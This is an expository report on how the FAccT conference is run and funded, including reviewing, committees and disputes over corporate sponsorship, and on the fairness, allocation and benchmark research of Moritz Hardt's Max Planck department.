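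The number of reviewers has not kept up with the number of papers. FAccT (2025) had almost 700 reviewers for 812 submissions, and FAccT (2026) had 640 for 985. Three reviewers and an area chair considered each paper that passed the initial checks. In 2026 the chairs let authors revise and resubmit promising papers within three and a half weeks. They accepted 109 papers at once and sent back 304 for revision, of which they later accepted 216. Two-thirds of the papers in Montreal came through this new procedure. The chairs credited it, along with the quality of the submissions, for the larger number of accepted papers, but nobody can tell how many of the 216 would have been accepted under the old rules.

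Some reviewers in 2026 also suspected that authors had used language models without disclosing it. ACM's rules at the time allowed language models to polish grammar but not to write text. Some reviewers and area chairs policed this rule instead of engaging with the papers, and the program chairs asked their successors for a systematic policy.

### What the two committees decide

The Executive Committee has seven to nine members, who each serve a single three-year term under the current bylaws. It sets the strategy, chooses the sponsorship and diversity chairs, and helps choose the program chairs. It can dismiss any of these chairs, or the general chairs, by a two-thirds vote. FAccT (2019) adopted the strategy in the month of the Atlanta conference, and its first goal is to be a top-tier publication venue.

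The Steering Committee is much larger, with 72 members in a 2023 count. In the bylaws it is "analogous to an advisory board", but it votes on bids from would-be general chairs, who propose themselves together with a location. It must also approve new members of the Executive Committee and any change to the bylaws, and it votes on disputed sponsors.

The program chairs, not the Steering Committee or the Executive Committee, select papers, using reviewers who don't know the authors' names. Anyone may nominate someone for the Steering Committee, but a small group drawn from the two committees chooses its members. The Executive Committee nominates its own new members. Ordinary attendees don't elect either committee.

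The general chairs draw up each year's budget. In 2022 the conference took in $775,000 and spent $786,500. Its largest expense was $190,000 for travel support and accessibility grants, and it paid the ACM a fee of $110,000. The ACM had made a one-time gift of $223,000, which covered more than a quarter of that year's costs.

### The weight of quantitative fairness research

In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues examined all 224 of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full-length. They classified the papers by hand, used software to group them by vocabulary, and mapped the citations between them. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, compared with 26% each for accountability and transparency. About 61% of the papers belonged to science and engineering, 30% to the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10% to law. Papers could count toward more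 than one topic or field.

Most of the papers on fairness examined differences in outcomes between groups, and few considered whether procedures were fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation. Researchers also often reused the same data. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 17% used the COMPAS records.

The citation map, which also covers work published outside the conference, shows Hardt's influence. The most cited paper in the cluster on fairness and machine learning was Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 paper on equality of opportunity. The most cited paper in a smaller cluster on strategic behavior was *Strategic Classification*, which Hardt wrote with three colleagues in 2015. Laufer and colleagues had incomplete citation data, so they compared two databases to check that their general findings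 held up.

The share of work on law, social science and ethics grew over the four years, and the share on accountability rose each year. In 2026 the largest group of accepted papers, 115 of 325, was about evaluations and how people carry them out. Another 78 were about people's experiences and interactions with systems, 40 were about power and practice, 30 were about law and policy, and 30 were about normative foundations. These categories differ from those of Laufer and colleagues, so the figures don't measure how far quantitative fairness work has declined. On its home page, FAccT now invites research on whether institutions should hand decisions to computing systems at all, a question the FATML organizers had raised in 2016.

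Laufer and colleagues also sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 for exposing members to other disciplines. They were less sure that having reviewers from many disciplines had improved peer review, rating this 3.11. They rated the intellectual merit of work on algorithms highly, but its broader impact and future priority lower. Some complained that narrow technical definitions help companies excuse what they already do. Others complained of contempt for engineers, and some asked whether the community wanted to do things or merely criticize them.

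The survey is much weaker evidence than the count of papers. Only 6.5% of those invited replied, and the respondents were self-selected. Three-quarters had a background in science or engineering, and none of those who described their politics called themselves conservative or libertarian. The survey also left out people who had only attended or whose papers had been rejected. The researchers disclosed that they were affiliated with the conference and had begun the study convinced that the conference needed a wider range of topics and politics.

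### CRAFT and the dispute over corporate money

Several survey respondents worried about the influence of technology companies, which had helped fund the conference from the start. Google and Facebook Research helped pay for the 2018 meeting, along with the MacArthur Foundation and others.

In 2020 the organizers made room for critics with a program called CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency). They invited activists, artists and scholars from any discipline to design sessions that challenged the field. They received 52 proposals and accepted 13, and the sessions ran on two of the conference's four days in Barcelona. One session used Black feminist thought and poetry to discuss justice.

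In a retrospective for FAT*, CRAFT's co-chairs, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses, said they were only partly satisfied. Industry was involved in 18 of the proposals and advocacy groups in 6. Only two came from computer scientists, whose assumptions CRAFT was meant to question. Outsiders had to apply to a committee for financial help, and the co-chairs feared that this amounted to containment, with a few critics let in under safe conditions while sponsors took credit for diversity. They asked whether CRAFT should continue, and it was still part of the program in Montreal.

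In 2021 the conference dropped Google as a sponsor. Google had recently forced out Timnit Gebru, a former member of the Executive Committee, in a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run sponsorship, said Google's support could impede the conference's strategic plan. But according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, the conference still took money from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google.

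The sharpest criticism appeared in the conference's own proceedings, where Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that companies use the conference as proof of their commitment to ethics, while the people whom algorithms harm go unheard. They made the same criticism of CRAFT because they thought it drew critics into producing an apolitical consensus on AI ethics.

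Their main example was a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. A team led by Wilson, the former program co-chair, audited the software with the company's cooperation. Pymetrics paid the team and gave it the criteria to test, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. Young and colleagues pointed to medicine, where studies funded by drug companies tend to favor those companies' products. They called for stricter handling of such conflicts of interest, more space for activists, and a conference that encourages open disagreement.

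The comparison with medicine fits the Pymetrics paper well, since a company was paying for research on its own product. It less clearly fits general gifts to a conference. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) dealt only with those gifts in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, because the Executive Committee had told them to leave sponsored research aside. They therefore couldn't answer the strongest part of the criticism.

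Barocas and Hildebrandt found that companies provided 71% of the $365,000 in sponsorship for 2022. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the philanthropic organization Luminate each gave $75,000. The Steering Committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors that year. Barocas and Hildebrandt conceded that such votes may single out companies with recent scandals and spare similar ones. They also found that a quarter of the Steering Committee, and two of the six members of the Executive Committee, had ties to frequent sponsors. Barocas has worked for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was the smallest sponsor, at $5,000.

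They listed several dangers of sponsorship. It can distort the research agenda, lend companies legitimacy, put off potential participants and leave the conference unable to refuse a demand. But they also gave reasons to accept corporate money:

- It keeps registration fees low and pays for people who could not otherwise come.
- It works as a kind of tax on companies that contribute to the problems under discussion.
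- Foundations are not fully independent either, since much of their money comes from industry fortunes and investments.
- If the conference relied on foundations instead, it might take money away from civil society groups that have no alternative.

The financial argument is sound but slightly overstated. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs in 2022 at $386,500, nearly $200,000 more than registration fees brought in. But the items they call essential add up to only $336,500, which makes the gap about $150,000. The $50,000 discrepancy equals the budget for invited speakers, which they classify elsewhere as inessential. Even with the smaller gap, the conference would have had to raise its fees a great deal or find other money.

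Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors pay between $10,000 and $75,000 into a general fund and have no say over papers, speakers or committees. In return they get publicity and free registrations, and those who pay $30,000 or more also get the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. If at least two members of the Steering Committee object to a sponsor, the committee votes, and it rejects the sponsor only if a majority votes against it. This procedure began as a temporary measure for 2022, according to FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits*.

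In October 2023 the Steering Committee tightened the bylaws. Members of the Steering and Executive Committees must now disclose their employers, funding and financial interests, and the Executive Committee cannot appoint a company employee if it already has one as a member. The conference still depends on outside money, but it should publish what each sponsor gives and receives, and it aims to get no more than 20% of its sponsorship from any one source. That target would have made little difference in 2022, when the four largest sponsors each gave 20.5%.

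### What participants want from the conference

At the 2025 town hall in Athens, a speaker who raised concerns about corporate funding got a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, found opinion more divided than the applause suggested. At a CRAFT session they ran at the same conference, six participants working in pairs wrote 33 statements about what FAccT is and should be. The researchers put these on Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own. A total of 128 people had voted by August 1 on the 59 statements that the researchers kept.

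| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big corporations should not sponsor FAccT | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| FAccT should take only the minimum industry funding it needs | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| FAccT should rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |
| FAccT must remain a top venue for research on computing and social justice | 72% | – | – |
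| FAccT should generate forms of solidarity such as mutual aid | 44% | 20% | 36% |

Voters wanted to keep the grants but did not agree on who should pay for them. Dudy and colleagues also report that 72% of voters wanted FAccT to scrutinize the prominence of corporate papers. That figure is hard to interpret because the same statement also proposed including more people and topics from outside the United States and Europe, and voters could not vote on the two proposals separately.

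Voters broadly supported FAccT as a place to publish research and meet collaborators, but no other role had broad support. A quarter thought the conference was mostly about computer science, and 47% disagreed. Forty-one percent said it fails to give people outside universities practical guidance, while 42% passed on that question.

These percentages may not hold for the whole community, because participants volunteered and someone with several devices could have voted more than once. Six people wrote more than half of the statements, and early statements collected more votes because only nine participants came back after their first session. Dudy and colleagues gave FAccT's leadership a draft report on the results but could not promise participants that the organizers would act on it. Voters had little idea whether the conference was following up well on earlier requests, and 57% passed when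 asked.

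## Where Hardt's department stands in the community now

Hardt left a professorship at Berkeley to found the department of Social Foundations of Computation at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which he joined part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022. In the announcement on idw, a German science news service, he said he wanted to extend computer science into a social science instead of only studying isolated consequences of technology. The department began with four research areas: uses of machine learning in social and economic life, mathematical models of how people behave, the reliability of statistical methods and datasets, and ways to express values and norms in mathematics.

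*Scientific foundations for machine learning in the social world*, the mission statement of Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2026, describes aims closely related to fairness but does not use the word. The researchers study how machine learning distributes resources and opportunity, and they want to give people tools to evaluate and contest algorithms.

### Who works on fairness

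The institute expected the department to grow to about two dozen scientists. In October 2026, Hardt listed 12 doctoral students on his home page, 10 of whom he supervises jointly with other researchers. He also disclosed that he had co-founded a company, grubel, that year. His former student Lydia Liu, the first author of the 2018 paper on delayed impact, is an assistant professor at Princeton. Another former student, Smitha Milli, who co-wrote both of his 2019 conference papers, works at Meta.

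Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who had worked with Hardt in Berkeley, helped build the department as a group leader. The *Folktexts* project page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists her under a separate group, Algorithms and Society, and as a fellow of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen.

Ana-Andreea Stoica joined as a group leader in 2023, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Algorithmic Fairness*. She works on machine learning and economics, and on fairness in social networks. In *Fairness Rising from the Ranks* (2024), Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau studied HITS and PageRank, two algorithms that rank people or pages by their links. When people mostly link to others like themselves, HITS makes a minority's disadvantage worse. PageRank mostly reproduces the existing pattern of links, and it can balance representation at the very top.

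Stoica also studied how to choose the first people to receive information that then spreads through a network. Suppose that half the time everyone in one group hears the news and nobody in the other does, and the rest of the time the reverse happens. The averages are equal, so the campaign passes many fairness tests even though it always leaves one group out. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), including Stoica, designed a measure that detects this problem and an algorithm that improves fairness by that measure with little loss of reach.

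### Testing seven years of fairness methods

The department's most direct contribution to the older debate about classifiers is *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), by André Cruz, a doctoral student, and Hardt. The 2016 postprocessing method, which equalizes error rates by setting a threshold for each group, had prompted hundreds of papers by researchers who hoped to improve on it, some by changing the data before training and others by changing the training itself. Cruz and Hardt tested whether these more complicated methods were better.

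They saw two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required postprocessing to match the groups' error rates exactly but allowed their own methods to leave a gap, which makes higher accuracy easier to achieve. The comparisons also used different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better only because its model was better.

Cruz and Hardt dealt with the gap by writing a version of postprocessing that tolerates one of any chosen size, r. In the lending example, let TPR be the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and FPR the share of defaulters. For every pair of groups a and b, the lender must satisfy:

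|TPR(a) − TPR(b)| ≤ r and |FPR(a) − FPR(b)| ≤ r

A computer can find the thresholds that minimize the loss from errors under these limits, usually in a few seconds. Even a small tolerance can remove the need for random decisions, as allowing a gap of five percentage points did in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples.

Cruz and Hardt dealt with the different models through a step they call unprocessing. Suppose an ordinary model is right 82% of the time, with a gap of 20 points between groups, and a fairness method is right 79% of the time, with a gap of 5 points. Neither is clearly better. Cruz and Hardt take the fairness method's scores and choose each group's threshold for accuracy alone. If accuracy rises only to 80%, those scores are worse than the ordinary model's. Postprocessing the ordinary model to a 5-point gap should then give a better result than the fairness method.

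Five of Cruz and Hardt's six datasets come from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and have between 0.6 million and 2.3 million rows each. The tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The sixth dataset covers about 49,000 people's use of medical services. Cruz and Hardt used four standard kinds of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, for a total of 20 combinations, and trained 50 versions of each. They did this twice for each census dataset, once with four racial groups and once with two, and once for the medical data, which made 11 tests and 11,000 models.

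In each test, they picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They then postprocessed it to a range of gaps and compared the results with all 1,000 models on data they had held back. At every gap, the postprocessed model was at least as accurate as any competitor, within the margin of error.

On three of the five census datasets with four racial groups, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Longer training may be part of the reason, since two of the methods took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. The study supports getting the most accurate scores available, by any method, and then using thresholds to equalize the error rates.

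The result fits the 2016 proof that postprocessing works best when the original score predicts as well as the data allow. Models made of many small decision trees probably come close to this limit on large tables of data, and they gave the best scores on every census dataset. In 2017 Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where postprocessing does badly, but Cruz and Hardt found no such cases in their data. They were less sure about small datasets, where scores may be further from the limit.

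Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they could include only methods with usable software. Hardt was judging his own method, mostly on datasets he had helped assemble, though the two published their code and the results for every model. They left out the COMPAS data because of its known flaws. Their comparison doesn't address legal objections to using race in setting a threshold, and they wrote that it "says nothing new" about whether anyone should equalize error rates at all. They presented the work as a talk at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

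### Whether help requires predictions about individuals

All these methods start from a prediction about each person. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2025), a FAccT paper, Hardt and three colleagues asked whether schools need such predictions. Many American schools use early warning systems to identify students who may drop out, which Rayid Ghani had discussed on the Montreal panel. The researchers studied nearly a decade of data from Wisconsin's statewide system. The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

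They argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at students' surroundings, such as their schools and districts. If most students at risk attend the same few schools, choosing schools is enough to find them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. In their model, individual predictions beat averages for whole schools or neighborhoods only if the schools or neighborhoods differ little from one another and there is enough money to help many people.

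This is a useful challenge to companies that sell risk scores, but it raises a fairness problem. A student at risk in a school with few dropouts would get no help, while a similar student elsewhere would get help. That conflicts with the principle in "Fairness Through Awareness" that similar people should be treated similarly. A state might still accept the conflict if the alternative is an expensive system with no clear benefit.

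In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) studied how much data an agency needs to decide which groups to help. The agency can treat K of M groups, such as schools, and wants a total benefit within a fraction ε of the best possible. The usual approach is to run a trial that estimates the benefit in every group to within ε, which takes a number of participants proportional to M/ε². Casacuberta and Hardt proved that M/ε is typically enough.

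They reason that most errors in the estimates don't matter. A group far above or below the cutoff is easy to classify even from a rough estimate. Groups near the cutoff are easy to confuse, but they benefit by similar amounts, so confusing them reduces the total benefit only slightly. If each estimate is off by at most ρ, only groups within about ρ of the cutoff might be misclassified. When benefits are spread fairly evenly, there are about ρM such groups, and each mistake reduces the total by about ρ, for a total loss of about ρ²M. The agency can therefore set ρ to about √ε. To get within 1% of the best total, it needs estimates accurate to about 0.1 instead of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and so roughly a hundredth as many participants, ignoring constant factors.

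The method did better than the theory predicted on data from five real trials in areas such as education and health care. Casacuberta and Hardt treated the estimates from each full trial as the truth and then checked how well smaller samples reproduced the best choice. The guarantee can fail if many groups cluster around the cutoff, close enough to confuse but far enough apart that mistakes noticeably reduce the total benefit. An agency can use the rough estimates to check for this and collect more data if necessary. The method aims for the largest total benefit rather than a fair distribution, so a group that gains slightly less than the others may get nothing.

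*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) examines two opposing worries. The first, from within fairness research, is that many institutions will rely on the same few AI models, so a person rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere. The second is that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's fate depends on which one an institution happens to use. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four ways of wording the prompt. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety, even with a single model. The tests show what could happen if institutions choose different models, but not which models they will choose.

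### The textbook and the state of the field

Hardt, Barocas and Arvind Narayanan published *Fairness and Machine Learning* with MIT Press in December 2023, after making drafts available online for several years. The institute calls it the first textbook devoted to the subject. It is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, and comes with materials for instructors. The book covers statistical and causal measures of fairness, along with legal and philosophical accounts of discrimination. The free online edition (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) discusses the state of society and disparities between groups before introducing formulas, and follows the process from measurement through data and models to action and feedback.

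The book also shows how far Hardt's emphasis has moved since 2016. The main contribution of the 2016 paper was a method for adjusting unequal error rates, but Cruz and Hardt cite the book for the view that such rates should be treated as a sign that something may be wrong rather than adjusted. Hardt's other textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2022), written with Benjamin Recht, includes fairness in a general course on machine learning.

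Hardt has said little in public about the state of fairness research as a whole, but in the 2023 study he and Cruz acknowledged "many valid criticisms" of algorithmic fairness in its narrow form and called for stricter evaluation standards. The department now describes fairness as a mature field with thousands of papers, large enough to justify looking back at what worked.

Narayanan is more critical. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argued that the debate about making algorithms fair "misses the mark" because an algorithm's statistical properties have little clear connection with what happens to people. He wants researchers to examine the organizations and politics around an algorithm instead. The Wisconsin study gives this view some support, since accurate predictions there did not clearly lead to more graduates. But Narayanan wrote the essay alone, and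 Hardt has not endorsed its conclusion.

### Predictions, collective action and benchmarks

Much of the department's work now lies outside fairness in the strict sense. One large subject is performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, which Hardt and three colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020. Suppose 600 drivers would normally use a road, but one stays away for every two cars an app predicts. A forecast of p cars then brings 600 − p/2, so only a forecast of 400 comes true. Researchers call such a forecast a stable point. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2025), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a platform improves its predictions by understanding people better, from steering, where it does so by pushing people toward what it predicted. The work continues the 2018 lending paper's study of how a decision changes the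 people it applies to.

Hardt has also studied how people can push back against companies' algorithms by acting together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, describes workers who plant a rare signal in their own data so that a company's model learns to respond to it. In experiments with tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, very small groups could strongly influence the model. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modeled delivery drivers who refuse low-paying orders to make the platform raise its offers. In their model, the average driver always gains, but when there are too many drivers for the available work, those who take part can do worse than those who don't.

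Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, are now Hardt's most visible subject. He has written a book on them, and in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." One problem is that some models have had more training relevant to a test than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models on the same material for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks. The study with Cruz took the same approach to fairness methods, using unprocessing to remove differences that could distort a comparison.

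### The department at the conference

Hardt's group publishes mainly at the large machine learning conferences. The table combines the April 2026 publication list of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems with the ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers that runs to July 2026. The table starts in 2022 and leaves out workshops.

| Conference | Department's papers | Of which by Hardt |
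|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 14 | 7 |
| ICML | 7 | 6 |
| ICLR | 11 | 9 |
| ACM FAccT, to 2025 | 2 | 2 |

These are minimum figures because the institute's list omits some papers and predates the 2026 FAccT conference. Much of the difference reflects the papers' subjects, since ICLR is a natural venue for a paper on language model benchmarks. But machine learning conferences also published most of the department's fairness papers, including Cruz and Hardt's study, Gorecki and Hardt's, and Stoica's on the spread of information.

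Both FAccT papers are about public institutions. One is the Wisconsin study. The other, *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), is about software that American prosecutors use as evidence, such as programs that analyze DNA. Defense lawyers often cannot examine these programs properly. The researchers proposed a way for the lawyers to search systematically for conditions under which the software fails, and discussed the legal changes this would require.

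Hardt's last documented role in running the conference was as a track chair in 2019. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024), his invited talk at ICLR, was about annotation errors and model rankings, not fairness.

Neither Hardt nor anyone else from his institute is among the 38 people on the Steering Committee list that FAccT published in August 2026. Isabel Valera, who joined in June, works at a different Max Planck institute, the one for Software Systems. The other six organizers of the 2015 FATML workshop, including Barocas, are also absent. Members serve four-year terms as individuals and do not represent their employers, so the list is weak evidence about a department's ties to the community.
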